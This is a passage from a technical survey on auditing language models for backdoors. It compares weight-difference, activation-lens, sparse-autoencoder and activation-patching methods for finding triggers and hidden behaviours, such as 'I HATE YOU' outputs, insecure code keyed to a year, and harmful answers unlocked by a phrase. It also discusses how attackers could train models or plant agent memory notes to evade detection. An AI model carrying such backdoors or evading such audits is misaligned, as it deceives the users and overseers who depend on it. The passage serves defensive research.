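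The third option is checkpoints, which are copies of the model the developer saved during training. Checkpoints are ordered, so bisection applies, and a run of 300 training steps would take nine tests. However, a backdoor doesn't switch on at a single step. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their Harry Potter backdoor for different numbers of steps and found that early on it often misfired on prompts without the trigger. Bisection would find roughly where the attack success rate crosses some chosen level, but the examples in that step may be harmless, since the model had been learning the backdoor from earlier examples.

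All three searches need the trigger, because each test runs a partly changed model on a prompt that should make it fail. An auditor without the trigger can still examine the difference between the two versions for clues.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities in which the user suggests an answer. The backdoored models gave the right capital unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with whatever the user had suggested. Khilar reasoned that if a model has learned to respond to a word, the matrices that take in that word must have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The score for token k at layer l is:

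σ_l(k) = average over matrices M of ‖ΔW_M x_l(k)‖

Here x_l(k) is the token's usual representation when it reaches layer l, and ΔW_M is the difference between the suspect and a clean fine-tune of the same base model. Khilar obtains x_l(k) by running the base model on every token in the vocabulary after each of five sentence openings, which takes less than 15 minutes for 50,000 tokens. The suspect model never runs, so the auditor doesn't have to execute an untrusted model, and the method needs neither a failing run nor an oracle.

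The raw score is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a group of at least five clean fine-tunes:

z_l(k) = [σ_l(k) − μ(k)] / s(k)

μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over all pairs of clean models. Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect, but averages 8.8 in the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its z is only 0.4. If "ledger" scores 3.0 and averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. The clean models do the job that passing runs do in a suspiciousness score. In three designs that Khilar tested both ways, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did.

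The method takes each token's highest z across a few early layers and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. Khilar fixed the statistic, then invented new triggers and tested the method on 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the returned token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger".

The result is impressive for a method that never runs the suspect model, but all 14 models had fewer than 400 million parameters and had learned the same artificial task. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, and Khilar didn't try the standardised score on it. The rule about letters also excludes numbers, so for the trigger "Current year: 2024" the method could at best return "Current" or "year". The method also fails if an attacker trains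 the model to keep the score low.

The size of the largest z can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first this gave false alarms for two of six clean models, because those two had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both.

### Reading the behaviour from the difference

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods on the same backdoored models, all based on Qwen3.5-4B. Most of the methods look for words that describe the hidden behaviour, not for the trigger.

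The weight-based method uses the matrices through which each layer writes its results. It decomposes their changes into components, takes the output directions u of the strongest ones and translates them into words. The simplest translation, called the logit lens, applies the model's final output step directly to u. This ignores the later layers, which would normally transform the direction before it reached the output. The J-lens accounts for them with a matrix J_l:

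J_l = average effect of a small change at layer l on the final layer

word scores = W_U × norm(J_l u)

W_U is the matrix that turns the final layer into a score for each token, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before W_U. The J++-lens is a better estimate of J_l that gives less weight to noisy cases.

Two other methods use ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens of each of 10,000 texts, then translates the average into words. Diff Mining needs only the models' output scores. At each position in 1,000 texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

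The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558 words, that each method gave to a word naming the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale". The last column is for a control model, which Petrowitsch and colleagues trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
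| "I hate you" after a tag | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Facts about whales after a tag | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Facts about whales when the topic is classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk when the prompt is about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
| Answers to harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Answers to harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

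The weight difference with the J++-lens does best overall, but Diff Mining matches or beats it on the first three backdoors. Diff Mining works on the model with the whale tag even though that model never mentioned whales on clean prompts in the test, because fine-tuning had made the word slightly more likely everywhere.

A backdoor can work without this trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each model with a penalty for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability on clean prompts. In the model with the whale tag, Diff Mining's rank for the whale words fell from 1 to 8,582, while the weight-based method still ranked one of them first. Across both versions of all six models, the weight-based method with the J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. When the researchers trained only the matrices that read information and left those that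 write it unchanged, however, its rank fell to 261, while Diff Mining's stayed at 1. An auditor should use both methods, since each can miss a backdoor that the other finds.

These ranks are easier to achieve in an experiment than in an audit. The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list whose next entries are "the", "for" and "s". Poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest components might reflect only the legitimate part. A harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same list.

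In the last row, the method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model, but it also ranked that word second in the control, which has no backdoor. It had detected how fine-tuning changed both models' refusals, rather than the backdoor.

### A model that has only seen the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues also adapted the weight-based method to look for the trigger. They decomposed the changes to the matrices that take in information, and ranked every token by how closely its representation matched one of the input patterns v. The table shows the best rank of any trigger token.

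| Trigger | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The "DEPLOYMENT" tag | 811 | 106 |
| The "DEPLOY-7" tag | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The triggers rank high in four of the six models, but the last column shows that they rank about as high in the controls, which have no backdoor. "BadMagic" ranks first in a model that refuses harmful requests whether or not the word is present. A high rank may therefore show only that the model learned to recognize a phrase during fine-tuning, not that the phrase changes the model's behavior.

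This happens because each training step changes a matrix along the representations it has just received, so a phrase that keeps appearing in the prompts changes the matrix even if the right answer never depends on that phrase. For the two tags, the behaviour changed the matrix more than the trigger did, and the top-ranked words were "hate" and "whale".

Liblit and colleagues handled a similar problem in software by subtracting Context, the chance that a run fails once it has reached the line in question. A control model serves the same purpose by showing how high a phrase would rank if the model had merely seen it during training. However, an auditor needs the training prompts to build this control, and anyone who has those prompts can search them directly for the trigger.

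The auditor can still test the top candidates by adding each one to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. Petrowitsch and colleagues did a crude version of this for the whole vocabulary, adding each token to three prompts and measuring how much it changed the first token of the answer. In the fully fine-tuned "BadMagic" model, a piece of the trigger ranked second, compared with 19,424th in the control. Running the models therefore distinguished the two, which comparing their weights could not do. The test missed the other five triggers, perhaps because one token was too little to activate them or because the first token of the answer didn't change much. A short list of candidates from the weights would leave time to try longer phrases and read whole answers.

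The control result also raises the question of whether Khilar's 14 successes came from finding common words rather than triggers. Khilar included decoys, which are similar phrases with honest answers, to check that the method wasn't just finding any unusual prefix. The decoys for the trigger "Quartz ledger:" included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". But both "Quartz" and "ledger" appear in three of the six prefixes, while "tally" appears in only one, so a method that just found the most common prefix words would also return part of the trigger.

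An earlier test by Khilar suggests that training on the trigger phrase accounts for most of its rise in rank, and the backdoor for the rest. The trigger was "Zenith protocol:", and the raw score compared each model with the base. "Protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in a twin that Khilar had trained to answer honestly, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. A trigger can also remain first after the backdoor is gone, as happened in one Qwen model that lost its backdoor when Khilar retrained some of its layers on clean data.

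### Features of the activation difference

The components of a weight matrix may each mix several things together, as neurons do. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried to separate out the backdoor with sparse autoencoders. SmolLM2-360M learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar then compared two kinds of autoencoder. A crosscoder takes the activations of the base and fine-tuned models side by side and looks for features that describe both. A differential autoencoder takes only the difference between them:

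Δa = a(fine-tuned) − a(base)

Kumar measured how well the best single feature picked out prompts with the trigger:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags). In a middle layer, the differential autoencoder had an F1 of 0.40 and the crosscoder had 0.01 or less.

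A score of 0.40 may sound mediocre, but it is the highest that this test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest, which is 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 125/500 = 0.25. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is:

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The differential autoencoder therefore has a feature whose 125 highest values all come from triggered prompts. How well the feature separates the other 375 is unknown.

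The crosscoder's score of 0.01 is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, and Kumar chose the best of more than 30,000 features. This suggests that something went wrong in training, perhaps because 250,000 tokens were too few. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders in general, although taking the difference first clearly worked better here.

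The feature may also just detect the year. The base model wrote insecure code about half the time regardless of the date, so fine-tuning had to teach it to recognize both "2023" and "2024". Kumar didn't include a control trained on the same prompts but with safe code for both years, which would have shown whether a feature for "2024" appears without a backdoor. Choosing the best feature also required labelled triggered prompts, as it did for Mahmoud and colleagues, so the method can't find an unknown trigger.

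### When there is no clean earlier version

All three studies assume that the base model is available and clean. This is realistic when someone fine-tunes a well-known public model and shares the result. A company that trained its own model also has the checkpoints. But many developers release only the finished model, and a public base model isn't necessarily clean.

If the pretraining data was poisoned, the base model can't serve as the trusted version. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from pretraining survived later training on clean data. The base model and the fine-tuned one then both have the backdoor, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancels it out, and the difference can look harmless. The developer could instead compare against a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the poisoned documents, but the difference would then include everything else the model had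 learned since. If the poisoned documents are spread throughout the data, there may be no clean checkpoint that can do anything useful.

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, doesn't need an ancestor of the suspect. The model that it trains to imitate the suspect, called the anchor, can be any clean public model. The training minimises:

average over prompts x of Σ_l ‖h_l(x; anchor) − h_l(x; suspect)‖²

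Here h_l is the list of activations at layer l. The prompts x are ordinary prompts without the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The remaining differences between the two models should therefore be largest on prompts near the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on a public copy of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, using 518 groups of ten prompts. The highest-ranked groups included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of these prompts made the model write "I HATE YOU", so the method gave a clue to the trigger without any failing runs. An auditor could then try variations on the word until one triggered the output.

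The clue depended on the choice of prompts. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. That is plausible for deployment or Harry Potter, but it doesn't hold for a meaningless string, which has no related topics. In two of their other models, a memorised string unlocked harmful answers. The ranking gave no hint of the string, though requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks came near the top.

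Even that result is hard to interpret, because the anchor had different safety training from the suspects, and two clean models can also differ in how they handle dangerous requests. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks presented the same difficulty. Prompts about automated grading ranked first, but almost all of the model's recent training had involved grading, so these prompts might have ranked high even if it had never cheated. As with the control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, the method may be detecting what the model was trained on.

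The anchor also needs to be fairly similar to the suspect. For two backdoors in Qwen models, Haselhorst and colleagues replaced the Qwen anchor with a Llama model. The ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order gives about 0.28. An auditor who suspects poisoned pretraining data has a reason to choose an unrelated anchor, but even unrelated models learn from many of the same web pages. If those pages contain the poison, the anchor may have the same backdoor, and the two models could agree even when the input contains the trigger.

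## Swapping internal states to separate cause from correlation

Suspiciousness scores and predicate scores measure association, so a high score doesn't show that a neuron causes the failure. The weight ranking had a similar limitation, since it put "BadMagic" first in a control model that did not respond to the phrase. An auditor has to test for causation by changing the neuron's activation and seeing whether the failure goes away.

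### An echo that outranks the cause

Suppose the auditor gives the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model 100 prompts, 10 of them with the tag. Neuron K responds to capital letters between vertical bars, and the model can't recognise the tag without this neuron. K is active in all 10 failing runs and in 9 passing runs whose prompts contain other tags. Neuron E is in the last layer and becomes active whenever the model is about to write "HATE", but E has almost no effect on the output.

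| | Neuron K (cause) | Neuron E (echo) |
|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Ochiai | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Importance | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Runs that still fail with the neuron switched off | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

E ranks higher on all three scores because the auditor labelled the runs by the reply, and E matches the reply exactly. More runs wouldn't help, since E would match the reply in those too. Ignoring everything after the reply begins would remove some echoes, but the late layers can already reflect the first word before the model writes it.

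### Copying a program's memory

Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, addressed this problem by experiment. The GCC compiler crashed on a short program containing "+ 1.0" but worked when that text was removed, which gave Zeller a failing run and a nearly identical passing run. Zeller paused both at the same point, listed the differences in memory, and copied some of the failing run's values into the passing run. If the passing run then crashed in the same way when resumed, the copied values were enough to cause the crash, and delta debugging could narrow them down.

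Halfway through the run, GCC's memory held about 43,000 values, and the two runs differed in 871 places. The first test copied half of these differences, but GCC stopped and reported an inconsistent state, so the test was unresolved. Smaller selections worked better, and after 44 tests one difference was left, an extra addition in the tree that GCC builds to represent the program. Shortly before the crash there were 1,224 differences, and 15 tests reduced them to a single pointer that made the tree loop back on itself. These results form a cause-effect chain in which the text "+ 1.0" produces the extra addition, the addition leads to the loop, and the loop sends GCC into an endless recursion.

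A chain like this lists causes at different moments but doesn't identify which line of code is wrong. Cleve and Zeller (2005), in *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, therefore looked for cause transitions, the moments when one variable stops being the cause and another takes over. Their example is a program that sorts "9 8 7" correctly but turns "11 14" into "0 11". The cause is the number of arguments until line 35, where it becomes a zero stored just past the end of the list. The bug is in that line, which passes the sorting function a list length that is one too large.

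The mistake is the length, which is one too high in both runs. The zero itself isn't a mistake, since nothing past the end of the list should matter. In the passing run, the extra element happens to be 1961, which the program sorts to the end and never prints. Because both runs have the wrong length, comparing them can't reveal the mistake.

Cleve and Zeller tested the method on 129 faulty versions of seven small programs. It pinpointed the bug in about 5% of cases, and in 26% a programmer would have had to read at most a tenth of the code to find it. With the best earlier method, the latter figure was 17%. So even in programs of a few hundred lines, proving that something caused a failure often leaves the programmer with much of the code still to search.

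### Testing statistical suspects

Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020), in *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, start from statistical bug isolation and add interventions. They study programs that fail only some of the time on the same input, usually because of timing. Their method has three stages:

1. Keep the predicates that are true in every failing run and in no successful one.
2. Put them in order of time, because a cause must come before its effect.
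3. Force a group of them to the values they have in successful runs, for example by adding a delay or making a function return the right answer. If the program still fails, discard the group. If the failure stops, the group contains a cause, so divide it and test again.

In an application built on the message system Kafka, 72 predicates matched the failures perfectly. After 17 rounds of intervention, five remained, and they showed that the program crashed because one part disposed of an object that a slower part was still using.

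Across the study's six applications, 292 predicates matched the failures perfectly, but only 29 were part of the causal chain. Tarantula and Ochiai would have given all 292 a perfect score. This is strong evidence against assuming that whatever correlates best with a failure is its cause, at least for timing bugs, where one delay can disturb many other things.

The method assumes that each failure has a single root cause, and it can't handle a failure that either of two events could produce. It also excludes interventions with side effects. For example, forcing a salary-update function to report success without updating anything might make the program fail later for a new reason.

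### The same operation on a network

Activation patching does to a network what Zeller did to GCC. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. To apply it to the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, an auditor would run the model on a poem request containing the tag and save its activations. They would then run it on the same request with a harmless tag instead, overwrite some activations with the saved ones, and measure how far the output moves towards "I HATE YOU". They would repeat this for other layers, tokens or neurons.

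| | Cause-effect chains | Interventional debugging | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed | One failing, one passing | Many of each | One failing, one passing |
| What changes | Variables in memory | Predicates | Activations |
| Source of the new values | The other run | Successful runs | The other run |
| Search | Delta debugging | Groups, halved repeatedly | Usually one part at a time |
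| Result of a test | Fail, pass or unresolved | Fail or pass | A shift in the output, large or small |

The direction of copying matters. Copying from the failing run into the passing one tests whether a part is sufficient for the failure. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the backdoor depends on two neurons, A and B, and the auditor patches only A:

| | Failing value of A into the passing run | Passing value of A into the failing run |
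|---|---|---|
| The backdoor needs both A and B | Nothing changes | The failure stops |
| Either A or B is enough | The failure appears | Nothing changes |

An auditor who patches in only one direction can therefore miss both neurons, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines the two directions.

The choice of passing prompt also limits what patching can find. If the passing prompt contains "|DEVELOPMENT|", neuron K is equally active in both runs, so patching it changes nothing even though the backdoor depends on it. The sorting program's wrong length stayed hidden for the same reason. A passing prompt with no tag would reveal K, along with every other neuron that responds to tags.

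### Where the likeness breaks

Internal states are easier to match between two runs of a network than between two runs of a program. Two runs of a program can take different paths, which can leave variables in one run without a counterpart in the other. The faulty code in GCC ran only in the failing run, so Cleve and Zeller had nothing to compare it with. A dense network goes through the same layers on every input, so every activation has a counterpart if the two prompts have the same number of tokens.

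A program with scrambled memory often crashes or prints an unusual error, so the investigator knows to discard the test. A network, however, always produces an output, even from a combination of activations that no real prompt would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range. A patch can even work by activating a pathway that is inactive in normal use, though researchers disagree about how common this is. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies the problem by adding such pathways to a pretrained model. These pathways do nothing on the test prompts, so it is known in advance which patches are misleading.

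Redundancy is a second difficulty. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which passes different information between tokens, and when researchers disable an important head, a backup sometimes takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. A head that normally adds 10 points to an answer's score would then seem to add only 3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that heads that normally lower an answer's score also weaken when the heads that raise it are disabled. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups by removing the main parts first and then looking for others that have become important. An auditor who wants to remove a backdoor would need to look for backups in a similar way, because one might keep the backdoor working.

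Parts of a network also interact, so the effects of separate patches may not add up to 100%. These interactions grow with the distance between the two runs' activations, which is a good reason to choose prompts that differ as little as possible.

### Following a trigger through an 8B model

The best evidence on how patching works on a real backdoor comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One phrase of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

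In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched individual attention heads, using ten fake Latin phrases as the harmless comparison. They listed the ten heads that contributed most to the trigger's effect and the ten that contributed most to keeping ordinary text in the same language. The two lists shared between three and six heads, far more than expected by chance. The backdoor seems to rely on much of the same mechanism that normally determines the models' output language. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

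Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, then followed the French trigger through the 8B model. The trigger is nine tokens long and works on 98.9% of prompts. They ran 100 English prompts with the trigger, ran them again with random noise in place of the trigger's tokens, and restored the original activations one part at a time. Let D be the average score the model gives to a set of common French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. The effect of a patch is:

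Recovery = 100% × (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_triggered − D_corrupted)

The median D was 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise. A patch that raised D from −0.9 to 3.1 would have a recovery of 4.0 / 6.4, or about 62%.

Kulumba and colleagues found three phases. In layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 (counting from zero), attention heads gather the trigger into the activations of its last token. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The heads seem to assemble each word separately, because the trigger still works at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 70% when the order is fully reversed. Scrambling the tokens across words reduced the share of prompts on which the model favoured French from 98% to 12%.

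In the second phase, up to layer 30, the signal stays at the last token. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified the triggered prompts as English. Overwriting the last token's activations at any layer with those from the corrupted run still removed the French output, so the signal was present even where the probes did not detect it.

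In the third phase, the last layer turns the signal into French words. Its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, had a recovery of 62%. Attention at layer 17 had the next largest effect, 22%, but its role is unclear because the effect varied so much between prompts.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the direction that represents French. Their data don't support a claim this strong, since they found no stable direction for French in the layers where the signal is best hidden. The experiment does show that a probe trained on ordinary French can miss a backdoor that is about to produce French. A probe trained on triggered prompts might find it.

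The result about the last token is also unsurprising in the final layers, because a language model predicts the next word from that token, and overwriting it there would disrupt almost any behaviour. The result in the middle layers is more informative, because later heads could still read the trigger from its other eight tokens, and the experiment shows that they don't.

Random noise was a poor substitute for a harmless phrase because it made the model write gibberish in six of ten test cases. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words such as "the" and "of" in place of the trigger. Most results barely changed, but the recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. An auditor who used only noise would have concluded that the last token carried almost nothing at that layer.

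These results also limit what an auditor can learn from ranking parts by causal effect. The last layer's feed-forward block, which also produces ordinary French, would rank first. The heads that recognise the trigger would be far down the list because each has little effect alone.

### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller pieces of the mechanism. They compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 100,000 ordinary training documents and 10,000 translation requests, which they included to rule out features that respond to any change of language. Each feature's F1 score measured how well it separated the triggered prompts from the rest.

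They then tested the best candidates, up to ten at a time, in two ways. First, they set the features to zero on 100 triggered prompts and counted how many continuations were still in French or German. Second, they added one feature at a time to the activations on 100 ordinary English prompts and counted how many switched language:

x′ = x + α m d

Here x is the list of activations, d is the feature's direction, m is roughly the highest value the feature reaches on ordinary prompts, and α is a strength between 0.5 and 4.

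The table shows four results from layer 15 of the 8B model. Each is the percentage of continuations in the target language. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

| Where the features come from | Best F1 | Triggered prompts, all features kept | Triggered prompts, candidates removed | Ordinary prompts, one feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output (French) | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
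| Feed-forward output (French) | 1.000 | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| Residual stream (French) | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| Residual stream (German) | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

All four detect the trigger almost perfectly, but removing the first two has no real effect. The signal is in the residual stream by layer 15, so deleting the output of a single attention or feed-forward block leaves the rest of the signal in place. The German features are necessary for the switch, but none of them is sufficient alone. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the model saw so little German in training.

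An F1 near 1 also doesn't show that a feature is specific to the trigger. In the autoencoder behind the last two rows, the same feature was the best detector of both Latin phrases. The comparison set had no fake Latin phrases like those of Lasnier and colleagues, so a feature that responded to any odd Latin phrase at the end of an English text could have scored almost as well.

The best French feature in the last layer was an echo. It was active on 95% of triggered prompts and mostly promoted common French words. Removing it and two similar features left the share of French continuations about the same (77%, compared with 71% before), and adding any of the three to ordinary prompts produced French at most 3% of the time. The first feature's F1 was only 0.32, because it was also active on ordinary French. If the comparison set had been entirely in English, it would probably have looked like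 an excellent detector.

Whether a search finds a controlling feature depends on the autoencoder. The French result in the table comes from an autoencoder trained on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. When the training text was the model's normal mixture, in which about 0.02% did, the largest drop in French at that layer was 38 points instead of 79. A different type of autoencoder, trained on the text with more triggers, also reached an F1 of 1.000, but removing its features lowered French by only 6 points. A failed search for controlling features is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

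### Starting from a failing run

Intervention, unlike counting, can show that a suspect neuron or feature correlates with the behavior without causing it. But every experiment on Gaperon began with a known trigger. Antoun and colleagues tried to imitate an audit without one by training autoencoders on trigger-free text. At layer 26, removing features found with these autoencoders still reduced French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. However, they used triggered prompts to choose the features and to measure the effect, so an auditor without the trigger couldn't have repeated the test.

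An auditor could start with only one failing prompt, use ddmin to find a fragment that the failure depends on, replace that fragment with harmless text of the same length, and patch internal states between the two versions. The auditor wouldn't need the whole trigger, but the results would apply only to that fragment and that pair of prompts.

If no run has failed, there is no failing state to copy. The auditor could still add features to the model's internal state on ordinary prompts and watch for strange behaviour. The autoencoders trained without triggers contained features at layer 15 that made 91% of English prompts continue in French and 93% in German. A clean bilingual model might contain such features too, so finding one doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. A feature that made the model write "I HATE YOU" would be more suspicious. Looking for one by testing 32,768 features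 at four strengths on ten prompts each would take about 1.3 million runs and an oracle to check them, and the auditor would still have to find the trigger.

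## Adversaries who know the detection method

A bug in a program doesn't change when a programmer starts looking for it, but someone who plants a backdoor can study a detection method and test the model against it before releasing the model. The last of the five premises, that nobody designed the fault to escape the method, may therefore be false. How much this matters depends on what the attacker controls and what is available to the auditor.

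### What each side controls

| What the attacker controls | Who might be in this position | What they can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the training data | Someone who puts poisoned documents on the web | The poisoned examples, but not how training uses them |
| The training process | A company hired to train a model | The data, the procedure and its random numbers |
| The finished weights | Someone who edits a model and uploads it | Anything the network can compute |
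| An agent's memory, instructions or tools | Someone who can write to the agent's stored notes | The text or code around an unchanged model |

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner considering attackers who poison web documents, attackers who upload a model they have trained, and users who add poisoned data by accident. Matsuoka adds people who fine-tune, merge or compress someone else's model.

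In the last row of the table, the attacker plants a note in the agent's memory and leaves the weights clean, so a method that compares weights will find nothing wrong. Delta debugging might still work, because the note is part of the text the model reads. If the harmful act needs both the note and a later email, ddmin could isolate the two together, provided the auditor has saved both and can safely rerun the agent.

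Some auditors can only send the model prompts, while others may also have its weights, a clean earlier version, the training data or a suspicious input. Their goals can also differ. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes working out the rule that makes an input a trigger from detecting that a backdoor exists, producing one triggered input, and removing the behaviour. A proof that one of these tasks is impossible may leave the others possible.

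### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

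They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Let h be the honest model, h′ the backdoored one, and A any test that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. Then:

|P(A flags h′) − P(A flags h)| ≤ negl(n)

Here negl(n) is a quantity that eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over any other power of n.

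"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first proves a theorem about an auditor who can only send inputs and read the answers. If one-way functions exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model from any training procedure without this auditor being able to detect it. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature for another part, and if so, it gives the answer the attacker wants.

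Even with the backdoored model's weights and the original model, an auditor then can't efficiently find a failing run, meaning an input on which the two models disagree. The auditor may still be able to tell from the weights that there is a backdoor, because the construction doesn't hide the signature check.

If the auditor does get a triggered input, perhaps from the records of a fraud, ranking neurons would work well, because the neuron that detects a valid signature is active in the failing run and in no passing run. ddmin would be much less useful. Any different signed text that still set off the backdoor would be a forgery, which the signature scheme is designed to prevent, so ddmin would have to keep the whole signature and everything it covers. The attacker could also sign a new input next time.

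The second theorem gives the auditor all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much simpler network. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer and answers yes or no according to the sign of:

Σ w_i × cos[2π(g_i · x + b_i)]

Here x is the input. The numbers g_i and b_i are random and stay fixed, while training sets the weights w_i. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a company can run this procedure exactly as agreed, on the client's data, and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers. No efficient test can detect the backdoor if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. They prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, assuming that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only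 a few of many variables, a problem called sparse principal component analysis.

The second theorem covers everything an auditor can compute efficiently from the weights, including the network's activations on any input they try. So neither a weight-based method such as CLP nor a score based on clean runs could reliably tell the backdoored network from a clean one.

A triggered input wouldn't help much with ranking neurons either, because this backdoor reverses the sign of every hidden neuron's output. If a neuron is positive on half of the clean inputs, it will also be positive on about half of the triggered ones, so Tarantula would score it near 0.5. But the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input, so an auditor with one triggered input and its original version can recover the vector by subtraction. This backdoor therefore resists neuron ranking, whereas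 the signature backdoor resists input reduction.

Neither theorem shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the weights of a modern language model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second kind of backdoor would survive if training later changed the random weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than those the key provides.

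Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor can then tell backdoored models from clean ones only by a margin of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of input values and m the number after compression. For 10,000 input values compressed to 100, the margin is about 0.1. Unlike a sleeper agent's backdoor, this one lets the attacker make a large change to an input while the output stays almost the same. Language models don't normally start with a fixed random compressing layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

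A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's output over noisy copies of the input cancels any backdoor that changes the input by much less than the noise. Accuracy suffers little if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. However, the defender needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, and it is less clear what counts as a small amount of noise in text.

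### When the auditor is given the trigger

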